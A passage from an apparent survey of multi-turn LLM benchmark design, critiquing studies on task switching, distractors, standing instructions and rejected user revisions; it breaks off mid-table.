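Each conversation ends with the original question, and all the question's original details apply, no matter how the conversation began. The verifier that came with the question can therefore score the last reply without a new answer key.

#### Rules for the schedule and checks on the answer

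A program decides what happens in each turn before anyone writes the messages. It follows five main rules:

1. The last turn restores the source task, with every argument revealed.
2. The first turn states a task and at least one argument.
3. No turn contains two tasks, or both the wrong and the right value of an argument.
4. The user reveals all the details of a task before leaving it.
5. Wrong values come before their corrections, and earlier tasks before the source task.

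A conversation with *g* switches and *p* revisions needs at least 1 + *g* + *p* user turns. Any further turns only reveal details. By default, the program joins fixed phrases to the new information, so a switch might begin with "Now let's think about this". This keeps the details exact, but it also gives the model the kind of cue that helped in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

The largest risk is that a detail invented for an earlier task changes the answer to the final task. To catch this, Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 solve the final task with and without the invented details. They kept the earlier task only if the two answers agreed or if the answer with the extra details matched the known one. They ran similar checks between the earlier tasks and confirmed that the extracted function and arguments still led to the original answer. Every wrong value had to replace one specific value, so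 that the user's correction would fully cancel it. If the false version were "48 of her closest friends" and the correction were only "48", the detail about closest friends might still seem to apply.

The method scores only the last reply, so a model can fail both earlier tasks and still get full marks. It also doesn't test whether a model can return to an unfinished task, because the user never leaves a task before giving all its details.

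### What six changes did to nine models

The main test used two reveals, two revisions and two switches, for up to seven user turns. Tack and colleagues applied it to 200 problems from GSM8K, 100 questions from BIRD-SQL (writing database queries), 100 from BrowseComp+ (searching documents) and 50 from SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software). All nine models lost 16 to 22 points on GSM8K. Losses were 3 to 23 points on BIRD-SQL and 3 to 21 on BrowseComp+.

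The results for GPT 5.5 show how much each kind of change contributed.

| Condition | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 80.0 |
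| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

On GSM8K, two switches lowered the score by 11.5 points, while two revisions lowered it by only 2. Switches weren't the hardest change in every test, though Tack and colleagues call them consistently the hardest. On BrowseComp+, they lowered GPT 5.5's score by only 3 points, while two reveals lowered it by 19. Adding changes didn't always lower the score. On BIRD-SQL, GPT 5.5 got six more questions out of 100 right with all six changes than with two switches alone, though that difference could easily be chance.

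The single-turn scores come from the original wording, so the losses include any effect of rewording. On GSM8K that effect must be small, because the score was still 96% on the reworded problem with two reveals. On BrowseComp+, a language model also rewrote the user's messages to sound more natural. Without a CONCAT condition, it is impossible to tell how much of the 19-point loss came from the wording.

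Conversation length does not explain the losses on GSM8K. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. When the researchers added three turns that only repeated earlier messages, it scored 87.5%. With seven turns and six real changes, it scored 82.0%. Adding repeated messages is a good control for any benchmark meant to measure switching, since switches always make a conversation longer.

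Four models did worse when reveals or revisions followed the last switch than when the switch came just before the scored reply, so a benchmark needs to keep the last switch in the same position across conditions. Turning on GPT 5.1's reasoning mode did not help on GSM8K (83% without it, 82% with it) and helped little on BIRD-SQL. GPT 5.4 nano matched the larger models in its family on single-turn problems, but its score fell far more in conversation. Withholding a hint from BIRD-SQL questions lowered GPT 5.5's single-turn score by 3.6% and its conversation score by 9.0%, so harder source tasks may reveal a larger gap. The conversations can also be used for training. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised Qwen3-4B's score on them from 64% to 76% without lowering its single-turn score.

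### Knowing the current task and carrying it out

A wrong final answer can mean that the model misunderstood what the user now wants, or that it understood but did the work badly. Tack and colleagues used two experiments to separate these failures.

In the first, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after each turn of a GSM8K conversation, and a model judge compared its statement with the true intent.

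| Kind of change | Correct after one | Correct after two |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
| Switch | 89% | 82% |

GPT 5.1 nearly always knew the current details, but after two switches it misstated the intent about one time in six.

The second experiment gave GPT 5.5 reminders on BIRD-SQL. A "prompt recap" told the model to list all the relevant conditions from the conversation before answering. An "oracle recap" supplied the correct task and conditions. In one conversation, the user's last message asks only for a count instead of a list. The oracle recap adds that the goal is to count customers who are female, were born before 1950 and live in the Sokolov district.

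With two switches, the oracle recap raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the single-turn version. Restating the correct task therefore recovered two-thirds of the loss. The remaining five-point gap suggests that old material can interfere even when the task is stated correctly, although 100 questions are too few to measure such a small gap precisely.

A later study, *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a larger remaining loss in conversations where the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.367 in conversation, 0.549 when the model also received the exact final requirements, and 0.778 in a single turn. Supplying the requirements therefore recovered less than half of the loss between the single-turn and conversation scores.

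Tack and colleagues' two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results can't be combined into one breakdown for either model. A new benchmark can avoid this by running both experiments on the same conversations. It is best to ask about the user's intent in a copy of the conversation, because the question and its answer could otherwise remind the model of that intent in later turns.

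### Why three coding agents scored zero

On SWE-Bench Verified, three models fell to exactly 0% after six changes. In these tests, the model works as an agent that can open files, search code and run commands. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 of these actions, called tool calls, per user turn. They raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached the original limit more easily.

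| Model | Tool calls allowed per turn | Single turn | Six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 100 | 72% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 84% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 56% | 0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100 | 86% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 86% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 200 | 76% | 76% |

According to the researchers, several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their calls and ran out of time. Fewer than 4 calls in 100 ran or edited code, and the agents used the rest to look through files. GPT 5.1 still solved 50% of the tasks with two reveals and 62% with two revisions, but none in any condition with a switch. A model that had only lost track of the user's intent would probably have solved at least a few of the 50 tasks.

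The zeros therefore partly measure the test setup. Running out of calls is a real failure that would matter to someone paying for the agent, but it isn't the same as misunderstanding the user. Nobody knows what GPT 5.1 would have scored with the 200 calls that DeepSeek V3.2 had. The different limits also make it unfair to rank the models by this column.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving every model the same limit and reporting unfinished runs separately from wrong answers. If many runs reach the limit, repeating a sample of runs with twice the limit will show whether the score depends on it.

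### Returning to unfinished work

A user who goes back to an earlier task expects the model to remember what they wanted and how far the work had got. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users interrupted five voice agents while the agents were reading out a result. After a simple pause, the agents resumed 74% of the time on average. If the user asked a question instead, every agent answered it, but they resumed only 49% of the time. The instructions explicitly required the agents to resume, so failing to do so was an error. Without that rule, an agent might reasonably assume the user had heard enough.

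Returning to an earlier task is harder when that task has its own history of requirements. For *Switch-SWE* (November 2026), Chang, Ma and colleagues built 200 pairs of programming sessions. One session in each pair deals with the main task from start to finish. The other contains exactly the same messages about that task, with work on four other unfinished tasks in between. A typical interrupted session has 22 requests and returns to the main task three times.

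To keep the correct result clear, each task has its own copy of the code, so work on one can't overwrite another, and every request names the copy to use. The verifier tests only the final code for the main task, with the same tests and the same time limit per request in both sessions.

Interruptions reduced the share of tasks that seven agents solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, with an average loss of 11.5. An agent's score without interruptions did not reliably predict the size of its loss. GLM-5.3 fell from 49% to 43%, while Kimi K3 fell from 48% to 34.5%.

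Individual session records show how the failures happened. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a later requirement correctly but left an earlier one incomplete, and its code passed only three of the seven tests for the new behaviour. In another session, GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right copy and made the repair, but when asked to submit, it inspected the changes in all five copies and failed to produce a usable submission.

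Interruptions did more damage when they involved files in a different folder of the same project than when they involved files in the main task's folder, although similar tasks might seem easier to confuse. The average loss was 14.9 points for different folders and 8.1 for the same folder. The two groups contain different main tasks, so the distance between folders may not be the cause.

The interrupted sessions were also longer, with 4.5 to 11.1 times as much text processed, so Chang and colleagues measure the effects of interruption and length together. An add-on that selected the relevant history and kept a summary of each task raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 31.5% to 47.0%, which eliminated its loss. This shows that the contents of the conversation mattered, but because the add-on both separated the tasks and removed text, it is unclear which change helped. A control session with the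 same amount of material on a single task would help separate the effect of mixing tasks from the effect of length.

### Interleaving several scored tasks

In an interleaved conversation, several tasks can each produce a score. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) puts 33 small tests into one long conversation. In one test, the user changes their favourite colour several times and later asks what it is. In another, the user keeps updating a shopping list.

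A scheduler sends messages from one test until that test ends or has to wait. It then resumes another waiting test, or starts a new one if none can resume. If no test can proceed, it sends unrelated trivia exercises or simulates the passage of time. It never runs incompatible tests at the same time. Filling the gaps with real tests costs less than padding the conversation entirely with trivia, but the full set of experiments still cost about $7,200.

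The researchers also ran the tests in isolation. The isolated version has a maximum of 11 points, while the shortest interleaved version leaves out one scenario and has a maximum of 10, so dividing each score by its maximum makes the comparison fairer.

| Model | Isolated tests | Short interleaved tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4 turbo | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 59% |
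| Mixtral 8x22B | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 19% |

Llama 3 70B lost most of its score, but Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x22B lost nothing. The missing scenario, which asks for the next chapter of a book, may have been harder than the others, so small differences in score mean little. The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that models struggle with interleaved tasks.

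Repeating a scenario can also make the right answer unclear. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran each scenario three times in the same conversation and told the model to disregard the earlier rounds. Some models still mixed up the rounds. Repetition may be a fair way to test whether a model can discard old information, but a designer who only wants to test separate tasks should give each task its own name, such as "the list for Saturday's party".

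## Adding distractors while an instruction stays in force

Suppose the user in the restaurant example asks for the 24-hour clock, writes ten messages about other things, and then finds the model writing "8:30 pm" again. The cause could be the amount of text since the instruction, or something in that text that led the model to stop following it. To tell which, the designer has to know what kind of distractor each message is and how much text it adds.

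### Four kinds of distractor

| Kind | Example in the restaurant conversation | Rule for writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Filler or repetition | "Hmm, okay." | Add no information, and never repeat the standing instruction |
| Unrelated talk | The user asks how long to boil an egg | Share neither the subject nor the answer |
| Look-alike fact | The user's sister has a table for six on Saturday | Make clear whose booking it is |
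| Tempting request | The user pastes a train timetable in am and pm and asks which train to catch | Make sure a full answer can still obey the rule |

Filler and repetition are the easiest distractors to produce. In *MT-OSC*, a study of how to condense chat histories, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) added both to the tasks that Laban and Hayashi had split into shards. They sent randomly chosen messages from the middle of a conversation twice, and inserted filler messages such as "Um." In a third version, called contextual diversion, a language model wrote a message that was related to the task but useless for it. For example, when a user wanted the prime factors of 4567 and 7890 in a dictionary format, the diversion was a remark that some people enjoy making decorations out of prime factorisation patterns.

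One or two extra messages lowered the average score of six models by 2.5% to 3% for filler and repetition, and by 7.88% for diversion. The diversions were several sentences long and the filler was one word, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Singh and colleagues also accepted a correct answer at any turn on these tasks, as in the SHARDED condition, so the extra attempts may hide part of the loss. Repetition poses another problem in a test of standing instructions, because the program may repeat the message that contains the rule and so remind the model of it.

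Distractors can come from any unrelated subject, as long as they don't give the answer away. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes cutting unrelated passages into 128-token pieces and discarding any piece that contains the correct answer. For a standing instruction, the designer should also discard text that demonstrates the rule. If the rule is to use the 24-hour clock, for example, that would include an article full of times like 18:40.

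Look-alike facts take more work to write. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tested assistants that have to combine facts from many past conversations. For each conversation containing needed facts, a language model picked five to ten of the conversation's keywords, chose a different subject and purpose, and wrote new conversations around them. The new conversations had to use the keywords naturally, draw mostly on the vocabulary of the new subject, and neither copy nor contradict the needed facts. For the restaurant booking, this method might produce a conversation in which a user wants help with a short story about a couple arguing over a Friday table for four. The story shares words with the booking, but nobody should mistake it for one. The sister's table is a closer look-alike because it is a real booking with the same kinds of details. If the user wrote only "the table is for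 six on Saturday", a careful reader could take it for a change to the original booking.

Tempting requests make the rule inconvenient without cancelling it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, built a benchmark called StateTrack-Bench around them, with three rules for the distractor turns:

1. A distractor shares almost no words with the standing instruction. Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts, must stay below 0.05, ignoring common function words.
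2. It is a plausible continuation of the conversation.
3. Later distractors bring in subtopics and side requests, so the pressure to abandon the instruction rises.

If the instruction is to answer in exactly three bullet points, the user might ask, as a distractor, for the pros and cons of each approach, which invites a longer answer. Five people rated a sample of these dialogues 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness. Word overlap can't detect a distractor that paraphrases the instruction. "A trio of short items would be great" shares no words with the bullet-point rule but still reminds the model of it, so somebody has to read the distractors. Zhu and Yuan also require that some reply could satisfy both the request and the rule at every tested turn. Otherwise, the user has given two conflicting instructions, and people may disagree about which one the model should follow.

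### Separating length from interference

A benchmark can separate the effects of length and content by holding the length fixed and changing the content. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 300 records in about 20,000 tokens. The wrong records are unrelated filler, records on the same subject, records in the same format about someone else, or records about people who share a surname with the right person. The test pads all records to the same length and places the right one equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Accuracy still depended on which kind of wrong record the model received.

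Qing and colleagues gave three models every conversation they needed and added up to 40 others, either look-alikes or conversations on unrelated subjects. They scored answers on a scale where 100 is the quality of an answer written without distractors. With ten additions, look-alikes lowered scores by 8 to 19 points more than unrelated conversations did. With 40, the models scored 47 to 57 with look-alikes and about 57 to 60 with unrelated conversations. Irrelevant text was therefore harmful in large amounts, while look-alikes caused most of their harm after relatively few additions, with about two enough to reduce quality by a quarter.

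That last figure probably overstates the effect of the distractors. The starting score of 100 is for a lightly paraphrased copy of the reference answer, while all the other scores are for newly written answers. Two good answers to an open question usually differ, so part of the early drop may have nothing to do with distractors. A better baseline would be a new answer written after a short, harmless addition.

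The reverse comparison keeps the mix of content fixed and changes the length. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports both comparisons. At a fixed length, the first few hard distractors made the most difference to accuracy. The study also cut the input from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. At each length, accuracy was nearly the same for all three shares, so it depended mainly on length when the input already contained many hard distractors.

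Researchers still disagree about how much each factor matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) attributes most of the drop in performance on long retrieval tasks to statements that compete with the right one, and notes that many earlier studies varied length and content together. In *MUDDLE* (2026), documents on the same topic hurt GPT-5 mini more than random documents of equal length, but the effect was small and differed between models. *GraphNIAH* (2026) found no obvious effect of distractor type on three recent models, but its distractors include essays, code and Wikipedia text, so the result may not apply to look-alike facts.

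Nearly all this evidence comes from documents and records. A dialogue benchmark can make the same separation with four versions of each conversation.

| Version | Material between the rule and the final request |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| Long and neutral | Ten unrelated exchanges |
| Long and competing | Ten look-alikes or tempting requests, with the same total length |
| Short and competing | Two of the competing exchanges |

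If a model scores 95% on the base version, 90% on the long neutral one and 70% on the long competing one, length accounts for 5 points and interference for 20. Neutral clarifications can serve as a similar control in tests of revisions. The two long versions have to match in length by tokens as well as turns. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found no meaningful link between the number of turns and the score, partly because a turn can be any length. The model's replies also add tokens, and a tempting request usually draws a longer reply than a neutral one.

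### Where to put the rule

In most tests, the rule appears in the first message, so its distance from the current turn grows with the length of the conversation. Test designers can separate the two by placing the rule in three different positions.

| Placement | Rule | Final request |
|---|---|---|
| A | Turn 1 | Turn 21 |
| B | Turn 11 | Turn 21 |
| C | Turn 1 | Turn 11 |

A and B have the same length but different distances. B and C have the same distance, but B has ten turns of other material before the rule. The position of the distractor may matter less. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text hurt performance on simple factual prompts about equally whether it came before, in the middle of or after the question. The harm stopped growing once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens.

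Another problem with a scripted history is that the earlier replies can remind the model of the rule. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that high-quality scripted replies that restated inconspicuous constraints helped models keep following them, and that the benefit disappeared when the replies were removed. Similarly, *Audio MultiChallenge* found that instruction-following scores stayed steady or improved in longer conversations, where the model could imitate earlier replies that obeyed the rule.

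An instruction to use the 24-hour clock suits scripted histories because it applies only when a reply contains a time. Ten scripted replies about eggs and films neither follow nor break it. A rule about bullet points applies to every reply, so each scripted reply would show the tested model an example of following or breaking the rule. For rules like that, letting the tested model write its own replies is safer.

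### Standing instructions over fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, took its rules from real users. A language model extracted them from one million chatbot conversations. Examples include "Don't use any pronouns" and a request for snarky replies. Each rule had to pass three filters in at least 70% of 100 sampled tasks: it had to make sense for the task, models had to break it when they weren't given it, and three model judges had to agree on whether a reply obeyed it. The second filter removes rules such as writing in proper English, which models would follow no matter how many distractors were added. The filters left 1,446 rules.

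The benchmark has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which invented people ask everyday questions. Of the eleven models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best.

| How the user gives the rules | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

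The last row compares one rule at turn 1 with three at turn 50, so some of the drop would occur even in a model that never lost track of anything. But once all three rules were in force, scores were lower in these conversations than in those that stated all three at the start.

In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long history did not stop the models from following a new rule. Distance from the current rule lowered accuracy, although accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the beginning.

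The judge rejected 11.5% of replies that obeyed their rule, which lowers every score but shouldn't by itself cause a decline over turns. When a conversation became too long for a model, the program dropped the oldest messages, which could include a rule given in turn 1. Anyone copying this set-up should check that the rule is still in the input before attributing a failure to forgetting.

*SEQUOR* does not compare different kinds of intervening talk, but *Persistent Personas?* (2025) suggests what such a comparison might show. On a test of precise constraints, the performance of models playing a character declined steadily in conversations made up of several distinct tasks, but showed no consistent trend in conversations that stayed on one theme.

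*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark with no fixed length, in which the conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row. At each turn a program continues the topic, opens a new one or returns to an old one, and it may add, change or remove rules. The program allows only one rule at a time from each of 12 groups of mutually exclusive options, so the user never asks for all capitals and all lower case together. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and obeyed every active rule in 14.1 of them, while Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9 turns and did so in 3.9.

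The researchers plot the share of conversations still running at each turn. The steepest drops come at turns 4–5 and 11–12, which they take as signs of a shared limit on complexity. A simpler explanation for the first drop is that no conversation can end before its third failure, so those that go wrong from the start all end at about the same time. Topics and rules also change as the conversation gets longer, so the curves can't isolate the effect of distractors. The printed formula for the user's patience is reversed and, if implemented as written, would end a conversation after three successes.

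### Asking one copy to recall the rule and another to obey it

Neither benchmark shows whether a model that broke a rule had forgotten it. To check this, StateTrack-Bench, released in October 2026, splits the conversation into two copies just before the scored reply. One copy receives the user's next request, and the other receives a request to list all the instructions in force. Because the list is requested in a separate copy, the request can't remind the model of the instructions before the scored reply.

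Each conversation contains one standing instruction of one of five kinds:

- **Numerical:** keep to a count, limit or threshold.
- **Format:** answer with a numbered list of exactly three items.
- **Persona:** write as a Victorian correspondent who avoids contractions.
- **Factual memory:** keep using a named fact or preference.
- **Logical:** never recommend a product that costs more than $50.

Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 and scored 125 replies per model. A reply succeeded only if it satisfied both the rule and the user's latest request.

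| Model | All turns | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures | Failures with the rule recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

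In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could state the rule when asked. Excluding Gemini, the figure is 27 of 32 (84.4%). Zhu and Yuan use the term "State Integrity Collapse" for this pattern, in which the model still has the instruction but no longer applies it.

Average retention changed little over time, at 90.9% at turn 3, 91.9% at turn 5, 90.7% at turn 7, 91.4% at turn 10 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini accounts for the whole decline, though it was already failing more than a third of the tests at turn 3. The average of the other six models rose from 95.3% to 96.0%. If each model's 125 replies are spread evenly over the five depths, one reply is worth four points, so the other models' scores changed by only one or two replies each.

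The paper also concludes that models fail more easily on exact rules about numbers, format and logic than on facts and personas, but it gives two conflicting sets of averages. In the set that matches the overall scores, persona rules average 89.7%, below numerical and format rules at 91.4%. Only the other set supports the conclusion, and it includes a score of 82.4% for GPT-5.4-mini on logical rules, which is impossible because that model had only two failures in total.

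#### What the recall figure leaves out

In the main test, Zhu and Yuan asked the recall question only after a failure, so they didn't measure how often the models could state the rule when they obeyed it. The 88.6% therefore doesn't show whether recall affects obedience. Some of the failures may not involve a broken rule, because a reply that obeyed the rule but answered the request badly also counted as a failure.

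A smaller check of 70 replies, ten from each of seven models, avoided both problems by asking both questions every time and scoring the rule and the request separately. In 17 of the 30 failures, the model obeyed the rule and failed only the request. In the other 13, it broke the rule, and it could state the rule in only 3 of those. In ten further cases, the model obeyed a rule that it did not state.

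Two models accounted for most of the failures to recall the rule. Claude stated it in one case out of ten and Gemini in none, although Gemini had recalled it after 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. In one example, Claude followed the rule in one copy and refused to reveal it in the other. A request to list all active instructions may look like an attempt to extract confidential ones. A designer could instead ask, "How did I want you to write your replies?" and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

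A benchmark should compare recall and obedience within each pair of copies. Suppose that in five of ten conversations a model states the rule but breaks it, and in the other five it obeys the rule but can't state it. Recall and obedience both average 50%, which suggests no gap, even though the two results differ in every pair. StateTrack-Bench therefore reports the two kinds of mismatch separately.

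#### Whether "collapse" is the right word

Longer conversations gave mixed results. Zhu and Yuan ran 216 further tests on the six models other than Gemini, using only numerical, format and logical rules. The models followed the rules 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50, but in a separate pilot its score fell from 96% to 82.5% between the same turns.

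At turn 50 of StateTrack-Bench, the models could state the numerical rules every time but broke them in five of 24 cases. All five involved counting something in the model's own reply. A model may miscount when it has to write exactly 40 words, even without a preceding conversation. A matched single-turn version would show whether it does, but StateTrack-Bench starts at turn 3. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that formatting compliance fell by 2% to 21% when a single prompt also contained a demanding task, so compliance can drop without a long conversation.

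The main test supports the finding that models sometimes break a rule they can state. This happened in at most 8% of all replies, or 3.6% without Gemini. "Collapse" is too strong a word for these results because it suggests that a rule holds for a while and then fails, but six models barely changed over 12 turns and the seventh was weak from the start.

*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) independently supports that finding. Models restated their constraints with 97.3% accuracy at the end of conversations, including many in which they had broken those constraints. Among the runs that drifted under user pressure, 72% showed the first sign by turn 2 and 95% by turn 3. Pressure seems to work quickly, so a benchmark should place some tempting requests right after the rule as well as many turns later.

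### Two hundred turns without a forgotten fact

A much longer test found no decline. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename. Each later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text, plus a request for a short summary of the session or an answer that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time. A DeepSeek model kept all 12 through turn 200.

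This is compatible with the failures in StateTrack-Bench because the task was mostly recall. The models' own replies also made recall easier. GPT-4o often repeated the important facts word for word in its summaries, so they had usually appeared within the last turn or so, however long the conversation became. One distractor was arguably mislabelled. When the user wrote "Actually, let's change the project name to BetaFish", the researchers counted it as false information and credited GPT-4o for asking about it, but a real user might have meant it.

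The same conversations could test whether a model follows rules if the designer dropped the summaries, which act as reminders, and chose rules whose effects are visible in its replies, such as using the 24-hour clock. If the model started writing "8:30 pm", recall questions asked in forked copies of the conversation at turns 10, 50, 100 and 200 would show whether it could no longer recall the rule or could recall it but had stopped following it.

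## Having the user revise, cancel or reject a change

When the user in the restaurant example moves the booking from 7 pm to 8:30 pm, the old time stays in the conversation, both in the user's first message and in the model's draft. Even a model that recalls both times perfectly must work out which one still counts.

Using the latest time isn't a safe rule either, because users sometimes raise a change and then drop it.

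| Change | What the user writes | What is active afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | "Make it 8:30 instead." | 20:30 |
| Cancellation | "Forget the window table I asked for." | The booking, with any table |
| Rejection | "Would 8:30 be better? No, leave it." | 19:00 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, a test of programming agents, write the bookkeeping as a formula:

*M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ \ *D*ₜ) ∪ *A*ₜ

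*M*ₜ is the set of requirements active after turn *t*, *D*ₜ is the set the turn withdraws, and *A*ₜ is the set it adds. A revision withdraws requirements and adds new ones, while a cancellation only withdraws them. A rejected proposal leaves *M*ₜ unchanged from the previous turn because the proposed change was never in force.

A model that always uses the last value mentioned will pass every revision and fail every rejection, while one that always keeps the first value will do the opposite. A benchmark therefore needs both revisions and rejections, preferably on the same tasks.

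### One database question in eight versions

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Intent-Eval, a benchmark of this kind with 414 tasks from Laban and Hayashi's sharded set: 104 on commands to other software, 100 on code, 107 on databases and 103 on arithmetic. They changed one requirement in each task and worked out the correct answer to the changed version. For each task, they wrote four conversations and four single messages.

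One database task is to find the cities where more than one employee under 30 lives. The answer is Bath. Raising the age limit to 32 adds Bristol.

| Version | What the user says about the age limit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Single message, original | Under 30 | Bath |
| Single message, directly revised | Under 32 | Bath and Bristol |
| Single message, change rejected | Under 30, then proposes 32 and rejects it | Bath |
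| Single message, change accepted | Under 30, then proposes 32 and accepts it | Bath and Bristol |
| Conversation, original | Under 30 | Bath |
| Conversation, neutral | Under 30, then two questions about the limit that give no number | Bath |
| Conversation, change rejected | Under 30, then proposes 32 and rejects it in the next message | Bath |
| Conversation, change accepted | Under 30, then proposes 32 and accepts it in the next message | Bath and Bristol |

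A simulated user reveals the task one shard at a time. The proposal comes after the shard with the age limit, and the model replies to the proposal before the user decides. The user then reveals any remaining shards, and the verifier scores only the model's last reply.

The neutral conversation is a control. It adds as many user messages about the same requirement as a proposal and decision would, but changes nothing. The match is imperfect because a proposal also introduces a second number, and the model may work out an answer with it. A look-alike fact, such as the age limit in another department's report, would provide a second control that includes a number.

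#### Keeping the two answers apart

The comparison works only if the verifier distinguishes the original task from the revised one. If no employee were 30 or 31, both queries would return the same cities, and a model that used the wrong limit would pass. In general, each task's reference answer must pass that task's verifier and fail the other task's.

Chen and colleagues apply this rule directly to commands, and to code when they have a reference program for both versions. For databases, they run both queries and discard the change if the results match. For arithmetic, the two answers must differ. In code tasks, the change always renames the function, and a program that defines both the old and new names fails.

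This rule doesn't catch every error, because a wrong query can return the right cities by luck. Running the query on a second database with different employees would expose many of these cases.

### What a rejected change costs

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight models. The bottom row gives the published means, and the other rows are calculated from each model's published scores.

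| Task | Single message | Original conversation | Neutral | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| Database | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| Commands | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| All | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 49.9 |

Spreading the task over several turns lowered scores by 36.3 points, far more than anything the user did afterwards. When the user rejected a change, scores fell by another 8.06 points, but neutral questions alone (the placebo) lowered them by 4.43, so the rejection itself accounts for 3.63. When the user accepted a change, scores fell by only 1.1 points more than with the placebo.

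Code distorts these averages, because the neutral questions lowered scores more there than either decision did. Most of that drop came from Gemma 4 26B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which lost 22, 31 and 30 of the 100 code tasks. Chen and colleagues don't explain why questions about a function's name would do this. Without code, the neutral questions lowered scores by 2.0 points, and a rejection lowered them by another 5.5. Because the placebo can have a large effect of its own, its effect on each kind of task is worth checking before subtracting it.

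Models also differ widely in how much a rejected change hurts them.

| Model | Points lost to a rejection in a single message | Points lost to a rejection in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.4 | 2.2 |

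The conversation column compares each model's score with the score from its original conversation. Three models each lost less than three points, so the average loss of 8.1 points mostly reflects larger losses by the other five.

Even in a single message, without a conversation, a rejection lowered the average score by 7.5 points. An acceptance lowered it by 5.7 points compared with stating the revised task directly. Some of this may be due to clumsy wording, such as introducing a change to an arithmetic task about a chef buying onions with "Before you go, I have one quick last minute thought". Intent-Eval has no neutral single message that adds text without proposing a change, so its results don't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the proposal.

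### Four rejections in a row

To see whether the harm builds up, Chen and colleagues inserted up to four blocks of two user messages each. Each block either asked neutral questions or proposed a new value and then rejected it. These are the average scores of four open-weight models with 7 to 26 billion parameters on the 372 tasks that had four different proposals.

| Blocks added | Neutral questions | Rejected changes | Difference |
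|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 11.8 |
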